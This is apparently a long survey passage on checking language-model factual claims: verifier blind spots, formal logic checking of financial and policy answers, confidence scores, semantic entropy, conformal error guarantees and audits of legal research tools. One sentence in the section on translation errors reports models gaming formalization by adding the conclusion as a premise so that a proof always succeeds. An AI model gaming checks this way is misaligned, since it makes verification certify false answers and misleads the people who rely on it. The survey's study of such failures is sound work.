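A verifier's average catch rate may not apply to a particular generator's errors. Two models trained on similar text can learn the same falsehood, and a verifier that relies on its own memory will then approve it. Suppose the generator makes 10 false claims and the verifier accepts 5 of them because it learned the same falsehoods. If it catches 80% of the other 5, it keeps 81 true claims and 6 false ones. The error rate is then 6.9%, instead of the 2.4% it would be if the verifier caught 80% of all 10, and an answer of 20 independent claims has no errors only 24% of the time.

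*ClaimDB* (2026) treats it as well known that language models tend to prefer their own answers. The effect on factual errors is harder to measure. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) compared several ways of checking answers drawn from company filings and other financial reports. In one, the model that wrote the answers also appears to have judged them. In another, an earlier method called FinDVer, the verifier was always Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how many wrong answers each method accepted.

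| Model that wrote the answers | Question set | Accepted by the model's own judge | Accepted by FinDVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | XBRLFiling (600 questions) | 456 | 55 |
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling | 87 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403 questions) | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67 questions) | 9 | 12 |

The Llama judge accepted about 580 of the 600 answers, right or wrong, so the first row is not strong evidence of shared mistakes. For GPT-5.5's answers, a different model missed about as many errors as GPT-5.5 itself. FinDVer also uses different instructions and its own search, so the table does not isolate the effect of using the same model to answer and to check.

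An and colleagues ran every checker three times on each of 563 answers to questions about written rules. Of the 558 decisions on wrong answers, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge approved 35, or 6.3%. If three judges made mistakes independently at that rate, all three would approve the same wrong answer about once in 4,000 cases. An ensemble that required three judgements to agree still approved 30. Most of the mistakes were therefore common to all three judgements, so asking again added little protection.

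### Checking by formal logic

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) explains that no procedure can decide in general whether one passage of ordinary language supports another, so verifiers estimate support with a learned measure. *Position* (2026) concludes that a learned verifier can therefore be sound only with some probability. Formal checking uses a proof instead of an estimate. A program expresses the rules and the claim as logical formulas, and a *solver* determines whether they can all be true together.

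VeriFin does this for financial figures. It takes values from the machine-readable data that companies file with regulators, and the calculation from the filing, the question or a list of standard definitions. For an answer v, it asks a solver whether these conditions can hold together:

(each xᵢ equals its filed value) and (e = f(x₁, …, xₙ)) and (|e − v| ≤ τ)

Here f is the calculation, e the expected result and τ the allowance for rounding. Apple's filing for 2025 gives $34,550 million for research and $27,601 million for selling and administration, so total operating expenses should be $62,151 million. The filing rounds to the nearest million, so τ is $0.5 million. An answer of $62,151 million passes, while $61,151 million contradicts the other conditions and fails. If the program cannot establish a value or the calculation, it abstains.

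Across six models and three sets of questions, VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5's answers on XBRLFiling, it accepted 455 right answers and rejected all 92 wrong ones, but it also rejected 46 right answers and left 7 undecided. (Kekatos and colleagues report 600 wrong answers in this test, but 600 is the total number of questions.) Some false rejections occurred because VeriFin used the wrong facts, as when it compared a correct 2025 figure with 2026 data.

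This test suits the method well because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the same kind of filed calculations that VeriFin uses. On FinanceBench, where the questions vary more, VeriFin left 20 of GPT-5.5's 67 answers undecided. VeriFin also proves only that an answer agrees with the filing, so it would accept revenue of $41.2 million if its source were the original filing.

#### Rules written in ordinary language

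Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks extend the approach to documents such as refund policies. A language model first translates the document into logical rules, M. When a chatbot answers a question, other translations turn the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. The solver then returns one of several verdicts:

- *Valid*: M and P together imply C.
- *Invalid*: M and P together imply that C is false.
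- *Satisfiable*: C may be true or false, depending on something the answer leaves out.
- *Impossible*: P contradicts M.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission prices. Admission costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no. The ordinary price is $35.75 with tax. But visitors may pay part of the price with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value, though using them reduces the discount to 25%. The price before tax is then $38.125. Fifteen credits cost $9 and leave $23.125 to pay in cash, so the total with tax is $35.34, which is less than the senior has. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

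On the 563 answers about written rules, the service approved few wrong answers and few right ones.

| Checker | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% |
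| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% |

An and colleagues, most of whom work for Amazon, report "soundness" of 99.4% for the first row. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, here 10 in 1,689. Of the 179 approvals, 5.6% were wrong. A checker that approved nothing would have perfect soundness, so they also report how many right answers get through. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but in this test the service recognised about one correct response in seven.

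The low approval rate may be acceptable where a false promise to a customer is costly, since the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to a person. The test is also a limited guide to real use, because the researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, by deleting conditions or reversing conclusions.

#### Errors in translation

The solver's result is certain only for the formulas it receives. If the translation into formulas changes the meaning unnoticed, the system produces what Kekatos and colleagues call a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) sorts such failures into invented, mistranslated and omitted premises. In the most blatant inventions, the model adds the conclusion as a premise, so the proof always succeeds.

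Even the reference translations used to test models' translation of sentences into logic can be wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) inspected two standard collections of sentences paired with logical formulas, and found incorrect formulas in 117 of 275 entries in FOLIO and 42 of the 100 examined in MALLS. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of the best model tested, Gemma 4 31B, from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. Some of the model's remaining failures may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. On unambiguous sentences, it scored 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS.

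Amazon's service reduces such errors by comparing three translations. In the test, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut right approvals from 317 to 169. Comparing translations cannot catch a mistake in the policy rules, because all three translations rely on the same rules. For example, the automatic translation of one airline's refund policy included a rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Another rule said that passengers denied boarding do get one, but it was not made an exception to the first. The rules therefore conflicted, and the service returned "impossible" for an answer that said a passenger denied boarding could have a refund.

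People can find these errors by reviewing the rules. For the airline policy, several hours of review raised the number of right answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and lowered the number of wrong answers approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. With so few wrong answers in the test, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test cases while correcting the rules.

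A reviewer must also look for what the rules omit, because the service ignores any part of a statement that the rules have no variable for. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the service may return a verdict of "valid".

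## Confidence scores and statistical error limits

A verifier needs evidence to compare a claim with, and for many questions a system has none. It can use a confidence score instead. Statistical methods can set the score below which the system withholds a claim so that errors stay below a proved limit, whether the score comes from the model or from a verifier.

### Sources of confidence

| Source | How a program gets the score |
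|---|---|
| Token probabilities | It combines the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the answer. |
| Stated confidence | It asks the model for a number, such as 0.8. |
| Self-judgement | It gives the model its own answer and reads the probability that the next token is "True". |
| Probe | It runs a small classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. The classifier has learned from answers marked right or wrong. |
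| Agreement | It asks the same question several times and compares the answers. |

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. If a model divides its probability between "Revenue was $41.2 million" and "The company took in $41.2 million", neither sentence gets a high probability, although the figure is the same in both. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn et al., 2026) used claims from long answers to test six scores based on token probabilities. For the model Mistral 7B, flagging claims at random gave an average precision of 0.189, roughly the share of false claims, and one of the six scores did no better. The best score, which is designed to count only uncertainty about what the claim says, reached 0.360, so averaged over all cut-offs, nearly two thirds of the claims it flagged were true.

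The usefulness of a model's stated confidence depends partly on how the program asks for it. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested open models that rated claims against a reference text. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no ones, and combining several ratings helped, but asking the model to reason first made no consistent difference. Larger models were not reliably better, and in the Qwen3 family the model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the one with 32 billion. Small entailment models matched or beat the language models with a fraction of the computation.

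A model can also express too much confidence in its answers. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) traces overconfident errors to a mismatch between how much doubt an answer expresses and how much the model's answers to the same question vary in meaning.

A model's activations may contain information that its wording lacks. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Azaria and Mitchell that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations predicted whether statements were true better than the probabilities the model assigned to those statements. But such a classifier needs labelled examples and may fail on questions unlike them.

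### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right. For example, answers given 0.80 should be right 80% of the time. Calibration doesn't measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A score that gives every answer 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold. A score that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of the answers given 0.95 are right.

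The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first score above has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second has an AUROC of 1 because it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

A system that withholds its least certain fifth of answers only needs confidence scores that rank answers well, but one that answers when its confidence exceeds 0.75, as under the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, needs calibrated scores. With enough labelled answers, a developer can correct calibration afterwards. For example, if answers scored 0.95 turn out to be right 70% of the time, the system can report 0.70 instead. This correction doesn't improve a poor ranking, because the answers stay in the same order.

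Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that good calibration would make it simpler to limit errors. If each claim's score were exactly the probability that the claim is right, given that the claims before it are right, a developer could keep faulty answers to at most 10% by releasing only answers whose claim scores multiply to at least 0.9. The researchers consider real scores far from this ideal. When they asked language models for a rating between 0 and 1, the models used only a handful of values.

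### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure of agreement is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed to get round the problem of wording. It works in four steps:

1. The program asks the model the same question ten times, with random sampling.
2. It compares the answers in pairs, using an entailment model or a language model, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
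3. It divides the size of each group by the number of answers to get a share pₖ.
4. It computes the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Suppose seven of the ten answers give the revenue as $41.2 million, two as $38.7 million and one as $14.2 million. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
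|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The second and third rows show that entropy is not the probability that an answer is correct. When the answers split into two groups of five, at most half can be correct, yet the entropy is lower than when seven answers agree.

This version needs only the text of the answers. *HalluScan* (2026) also gives its formula. When the model's token probabilities are available, Farquhar and colleagues use them too, and get similar results.

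The grouping step puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" together, but it can also split answers that agree. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the program counted the two answers as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from 2023 and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for self-judgement and 0.687 for a probe. It still ranked a wrong answer above a right one in about one pair in five. The probe did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than its training examples. Self-judgement seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for current models.

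Longer texts need extra steps. For biographies by GPT-4, the program split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model each question three more times. Generating the repeated answers takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reached the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes a less compute-intensive method by Kossen and colleagues, who trained probes to capture the same signal from a model's activations.

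### Errors that the model repeats

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are all right or all wrong, as Farquhar and colleagues state. They designed the method to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily with the random choices made during sampling. It does not detect misconceptions learned from training data. *HalluScan* takes low entropy to suggest "factual grounding", but low entropy shows only that the model would probably give the same answer again.

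Retrieval makes this worse for the revenue figure. All ten samples have page 12 of the stored filing in their input, so all ten are likely to give $41.2 million. The token probabilities and the model's stated confidence will probably be high as well. Each score correctly indicates high confidence in what is printed on the page, but doesn't measure whether the company has corrected the figure.

Rewording the question can expose some repeated errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a *semantic illusion* if the model answers the original question wrongly but gets at least one rewording right, with no added hints. It reserves "confabulation" for questions that the model gets wrong in every version, under all plausible settings, without expressing doubt. Neither resampling nor rewording will find these errors. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost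 the opposite sense.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), which examines whether semantic entropy misses some errors, applies it to single claims. The program draws 25 further answers and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. An additional weakness of this version is that the entropy over the three groups is 0 whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it. A program using it should therefore also check which group the answers fall into.

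### A threshold with a proved limit

Conformal prediction can turn even a poor score into a guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to the claims in an answer. They call the method *conformal factuality*. (In this field, "calibration" means setting a threshold from labelled cases, not the agreement between confidence and accuracy.)

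The developer collects n calibration questions like those the system will face and has the model answer them. A program splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. People then mark which claims a chosen reference supports. For each answer i, the program records rᵢ, the highest score of any unsupported claim. Keeping only claims that score above rᵢ would remove every unsupported claim from that answer.

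| Calibration answer | Scores of supported claims | Scores of unsupported claims | rᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.85, 0.50 | none | below every score |

In answer B, this threshold also removes a supported claim, the one with a score of 0.60.

The program next sorts the values rᵢ from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

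k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the error limit. With 99 calibration answers and a limit of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold q is the 90th smallest value. For every new answer, the system deletes all claims that score q or less.

The proof is short:

1. The new answer also has a value r, the highest score of any of its unsupported claims. Nobody knows it, because nobody has labelled the answer.
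2. If the new question is exchangeable with the 99 calibration questions, r is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the values are sorted together. (Ties can be broken at random.)
3. With probability 90/100, r is therefore among the 90 smallest, which means that it is no higher than q.
4. In that case every unsupported claim scores q or less, and the filter deletes it.

For an error limit α and n calibration answers, the probability of success is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The calibration set must also be large enough for the chosen limit. With eight answers and a 10% limit, k would be 9, but there are only eight values to choose from, so the system has to delete everything. A 1% limit requires at least 99 answers.

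The proof does not depend on the quality of the score, so even random scores satisfy the same limit, though using them removes far more supported claims. If a model repeats its errors so consistently that false claims often get the highest score, the threshold rises until few or no claims remain. The guarantee then still holds where semantic entropy alone would fail, but only if the people labelling the calibration answers recognise those errors.

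### What the limit means

Under the theorem, a 10% limit means that the reference supports all the kept claims in at least 90% of answers, on average over cases drawn in the same way as the calibration set. The limit applies to whole answers, so an answer that fails may contain one unsupported claim or several. The guarantee also assumes that turning the kept claims back into prose adds and removes nothing. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for that step, which probably preserves the claims but isn't guaranteed to.

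The 90% success rate is an average over possible sets of calibration questions as well. If the cases are independent, thresholds calculated from different sets of 99 questions have long-run success rates that vary around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A developer has only one set and cannot tell whether the resulting threshold has a success rate of 87% or 93%.

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claim. Suppose the filter removes every claim from 60 of 100 answers and leaves an unsupported claim in 10 of the other 40. The system has met its 10% limit, but a quarter of the answers that people read contain one.

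The average can also hide a group of questions on which the system does badly. If it succeeds on all of the easy 80% of questions and on half of the rest, its overall rate is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

and the limit holds. Someone who asks only hard questions gets a faulty answer half the time. An uncommon type of error can escape altogether. If 2% of the companies in the store have corrected their revenue, the system could report the old figure for every one of them and stay within a limit of 10%, even if the labels use the corrected figures.

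### How much text the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves, after finding many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research. The score that worked best was the number of further answers, out of five, that contained the same claim. For biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of answers with no unsupported claim from about 25% to about 80%. Removing about a quarter of the claims raised this share by 15 percentage points on questions from Google searches, and removing about a tenth raised it by as much on mathematics problems.

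Filtering makes answers vaguer. GPT-4's biography of the journalist Michael Valpy gave a full date and place of birth and mentioned three nominations for a literary prize. The filtered version omitted these details and kept his profession and the newspaper he worked for. In a mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, and took i⁻²⁵ to be i instead of −i. The filter removed that step and kept the two correct ones. The filtered answer still lacked the correct total, because the original did not contain it and a filter cannot add it.

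The losses can be much larger with weaker models and scores. With a target of only 80%, Rubashevskii and colleagues had to remove 82% of the correct claims from Mistral 7B's answers, leaving fewer than four claims per answer. Because the scores rank claims poorly, the threshold has to exceed the highest-scoring false claim in most answers, which also removes the correct claims that score below it.

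#### Results with retrieval

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested the method on a system that decides whether to search Wikipedia again before answering. The table shows rounded results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, calculated from the published averages.

| Questions | Target | All claims supported | Some claim unsupported | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | no filter | 81% | 19% | 0% |
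| HotpotQA | 90% | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 35% | 2% | 64% |
| Natural Questions | no filter | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 43% | 8% | 49% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 15% | 2% | 83% |
| TriviaQA | no filter | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 49% | 2% | 49% |

The filter met its target in every row, but partly because empty answers count as fully supported. On Natural Questions with a 90% target, only 84.5% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. The filter removes especially large amounts of text at the 95% target because each threshold came from just 30 calibration answers. The rule then picks the highest of the 30 values, which makes the filter stricter than the target requires.

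The score multiplies a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and takes the highest product. Similarity in topic is weak evidence of support, because a claim of $14.2 million is about as similar to page 12 as a claim of $41.2 million. GPT-6 Luna judged which of its own claims had support, so the error limit applies to agreement with its judgments. The percentages are rough because each collection has only 60 questions.

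### When the questions change

The proof does not apply if new cases differ from the calibration cases. In one test of such a difference, Chen and colleagues set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller open models. The success rate sometimes fell below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Some scores still met the target for some models but not all, and only by removing many more true claims.

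In another test they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Success rates dropped sharply below the target. Putting false claims into the calibration answers restored the limit if the share of false claims there was at least as high as in the new answers, but the threshold became so strict that many more answers came out empty. A developer rarely knows that share in advance, and underestimating it left the success rate well short of the target.

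In these tests, each question came with a reference text that was sufficient to answer it. In ordinary use, the search for that text can also fail, and replacing the model or the document store can make an old calibration set unrepresentative.

### Limits for particular kinds of question

A guarantee for each individual question would remove the problem of hidden groups. But Ye, Pan and Li (2026) point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that no method can give one exactly without further assumptions. A calibration set contains too few cases like any one question, and often none. Methods can, however, give guarantees for chosen groups of questions.

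The simplest approach sets a separate threshold for each group, which requires enough labelled answers in every group. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) instead fits a threshold that varies with features of the question and keeps errors within the limit for every group defined in advance. It also trains the claim scores so that more true claims are kept.

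Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small network to predict, from a numerical representation of the question, how strict the threshold should be, so they don't need predefined groups. The program divides each claim's score by this prediction, then sets a single threshold on separate data. The proof of the overall limit holds however bad the predictions are, but the improvement within groups has only been observed, not proved.

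The methods were compared on long answers in eight categories, with a target of 80%. The table shows the share of Gemma-3-12B's answers that had no false claims left.

| Category | One threshold | Adaptive threshold | Separate thresholds | Method of Cherian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
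| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Average distance from target, all eight | 6.5 points | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

A single threshold met the target error rate overall but left an error in 35% of the answers about artworks. The adaptive threshold corrected most of this gap and removed about as much text in total, taking more from artworks and less from movies. The method of Cherian and colleagues did better than the target in every category, but it removed 85% to 93% of the claims, compared with 79% to 88% for the single threshold.

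Ye and colleagues' system instead returns a set of complete answers, with a guaranteed limit on how often the set contains no correct one. A set containing both $41.2 million and $38.7 million would count as a success if either figure were correct, but the reader would still have to choose between them.

### Whole answers and linked claims

Deleting claims one by one can leave an answer that is true but useless. Emmenegger and colleagues select among complete answers instead. Their program samples 20 answers, multiplies the claim scores within each, and discards answers whose product falls below a threshold. It then picks at random from the remaining answers and an abstention, which always has a weight of 0.1. If m of the 20 answers survive, the chance of abstaining is

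0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · m/20)

or 10% when all survive, 31% when five do and 100% when none does. The program sets the threshold from labelled answers, so that the proved limit on the share of faulty answers is the same as with deletion.

They compared the two methods using Llama-3.3-70B. On mathematics problems, deletion left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. When the system instead gave or refused whole answers, the solutions it gave were more often complete as the target rose. The results for biographies were less clear. A language-model judge rated whole answers as more complete and helpful than cut ones, but it rated heavily cut biographies above refusals, so deletion scored higher when refusals were counted. Whole answers were also slightly more likely to contain an error than answers shortened by deletion.

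Another repair still deletes claims but accounts for which claims depend on others. In a proof that √2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" has no basis once the filter has removed "p² = 2q²". *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore arranges the claims in a graph and keeps a claim only if all the claims it depends on are also kept. The limit then applies to the correctness of the whole remaining argument.

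*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that this method removes up to 60% of the true claims when the error limit is below 10%. They attribute the loss to the method's score, which counts how often a claim recurs in other samples. Their version learns to combine several features of a claim into one score and then applies the original filter, so the guarantee is unchanged. It kept up to 141% more true claims on competition mathematics and up to 61% more on a mixed set of questions. These gains are relative, so they can be large where the older method kept very few true claims.

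### Limits on other kinds of error

A developer may care more about the share of false claims than about whether an answer contains any. That share is harder to control because a stricter filter can raise it. For example, if one of an answer's five claims is false, deleting a true claim raises the share from 20% to 25%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such measures, under the added assumption that the threshold does not depend too heavily on any single calibration case. On medical questions, its method kept more claims than existing methods while holding the share of false claims within the set limit.

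None of these limits prevents an answer from leaving out something important. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reverses the procedure to control omissions in summaries made of sentences from the source. For each calibration document, the program records the lowest score among the sentences that people marked as important. With 99 documents and a 10% limit, the threshold is the 10th smallest of these scores, and the summary keeps every sentence that reaches it. On average, at least 90% of summaries will then contain all the important sentences. The guarantee would cover a note that the company has restated its revenue only if the people who labelled the calibration documents treated such notes as important.

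## Using the methods together: error rates in complete systems

A developer can combine all of these methods in one system, so that later stages catch some errors that earlier ones miss. How much this helps depends on what each stage checks the answer against. If every stage relies on the same document, none of them will catch an error in that document.

### The revenue question in a full system

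Suppose a developer rebuilds the revenue assistant with every method described so far. When the analyst asks for the company's revenue in 2025, the system takes six steps:

1. It searches the store and puts numbered passages from the filings into the model's input.
2. A model trained to cite reasons about the passages in ordinary text.
3. The model writes its answer under a mask, as a record with a figure or null, a passage number and a short quotation.
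4. A program looks up the passage and confirms that it contains the quotation.
5. A verifier judges whether the passage supports the figure.
6. The system withholds the answer if its confidence score is below a threshold.

The first two steps make errors rarer, and the other four can block them.

| Error | Where the system can stop it |
|---|---|
| A passage number that is not on the list | step 3, always |
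| "About 41 million" in place of a number | step 3, always |
| A quotation that is not in the passage | step 4, always |
| $14.2 million, a misreading of the page | step 5, usually |
| The 2024 figure, given for 2025 | step 5, if the verifier compares years |
| An invented figure, because the search found no filing | step 5, or step 6 if repeated answers disagree |
| $41.2 million, read correctly from the uncorrected filing | nowhere |

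The last error gets through because every step after the search works correctly but uses only the stored page. To catch it, the system needs to check other documents, for example by searching for amended filings by the same company.

### How errors compound

Suppose the source is right 98% of the time, the system chooses the right source 95% of the time, and it reports what the source says correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and each makes the answer false, the share of true answers is

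0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.838

or about 84%. No stage fails more than one time in ten, but about one answer in six is false.

With these numbers, the assumption of independence makes only a limited difference. If no two errors ever occurred in the same answer, 100 − 2 − 5 − 10 = 83% of answers would be true. If they overlapped as much as possible, 90% would be. (An error can also be harmless, as when the wrong filing happens to contain the right figure.)

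The calculation also gives the highest accuracy a verifier can achieve. Of 100 answers, 90 report the chosen passage correctly, and 83.8 of those are true. A perfect verifier that compares answers with passages would remove the other 10 and raise the accuracy of the remaining answers to 83.8/90, or 93%. Any further improvement has to come from better documents or a better search.

### Citing during generation or afterwards

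The system above cites sources as it writes, but it could instead write the answer first and add citations afterward. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods of each kind, nearly all using the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their two main scores are *correctness*, which combines the precision and recall of the citations, and *coverage*, the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer.

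| Test | Citing during generation: correctness / coverage | Citing afterwards: correctness / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking single claims) | 94% / 27% | 75% / 74% |
| ALCE (answering questions) | 21% / 37% | 42% / 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents) | 12% / 65% | 12% / 78% |
| REASONS (scientific sentences) | 27% / 97% | 26% / 99% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between correctness and coverage, but only FEVER shows a large one. On FEVER, citing during generation produced more accurate citations but missed most of the expected sources. On ALCE, citing after generation was better on both scores. The FEVER figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. The paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words, but coverage was 27% and the combined score of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, so the two must measure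 different things.

Two raters from a university library also judged 100 answers for each method on each test. On average, the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of the answers whose citations were added later and 69% of the others. The paper calls this "answer correctness", though it measures whether the sources support the answer. The raters found citations that were invented or outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of the answers, respectively.

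Whether the model searched for sources mattered more than whether it cited them during or after generation. When the model cited during generation, adding a search raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% and coverage on LongBench-Cite from 11% to 58%. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing during generation where precision matters most. The first recommendation is consistent with the FullCite results, in which repairing quotations afterwards matched or beat enforcing them. But attaching sources to a finished answer can lead to post-rationalisation.

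### Legal research tools

The audit by Magesh and colleagues tested complete commercial products, and its hallucination rates count both false answers and answers that misuse their sources. The researchers registered all 202 questions in advance to avoid picking ones that the tools were known to fail. They ran the questions in the spring of 2024 and graded every answer by hand. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on the place or date, 22 that contained a false premise, and 30 that asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion. A separate grader checked 48 answers and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time.

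Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%, perhaps partly because its much longer answers left more room for error. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a smaller collection, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination.

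Each tool lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer and infer what had gone wrong. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer, and some answers had several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, wrong law, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
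| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The products therefore need different fixes. A verifier that compares answers with the retrieved text could catch many of Westlaw's errors, such as its claim that *Robers v. United States* established a rule when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. It would help less with Lexis+ AI, whose most common problem was the search.

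Overruled cases are the legal counterpart of the uncorrected filing. Lawyers have long checked for them with a *citator*, which tracks what later courts have done to a decision. Westlaw's citator marks bad law with a red flag, but its AI tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations in a second pass and suppresses the flagged ones. If so, the system hides the warning and keeps the false statement. Lexis+ AI presented the rule in a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it, which shows that a system can have the correction in its store and still get the law wrong.

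These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because the researchers chose hard questions and the products have changed since 2024. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* advises caution because of those changes, but also notes an April 2026 ruling in which a court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel. The lawyer apparently used the tool after August 2025. The case shows that errors still occur, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often.

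A later test gave better results. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 questions without knowing which product had written them. Vals AI later discarded one question. Counting only the questions each product answered, three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

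The two audits are not directly comparable. Vals AI gave partial credit, told the products which jurisdiction to search, and let vendors withdraw before publication. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

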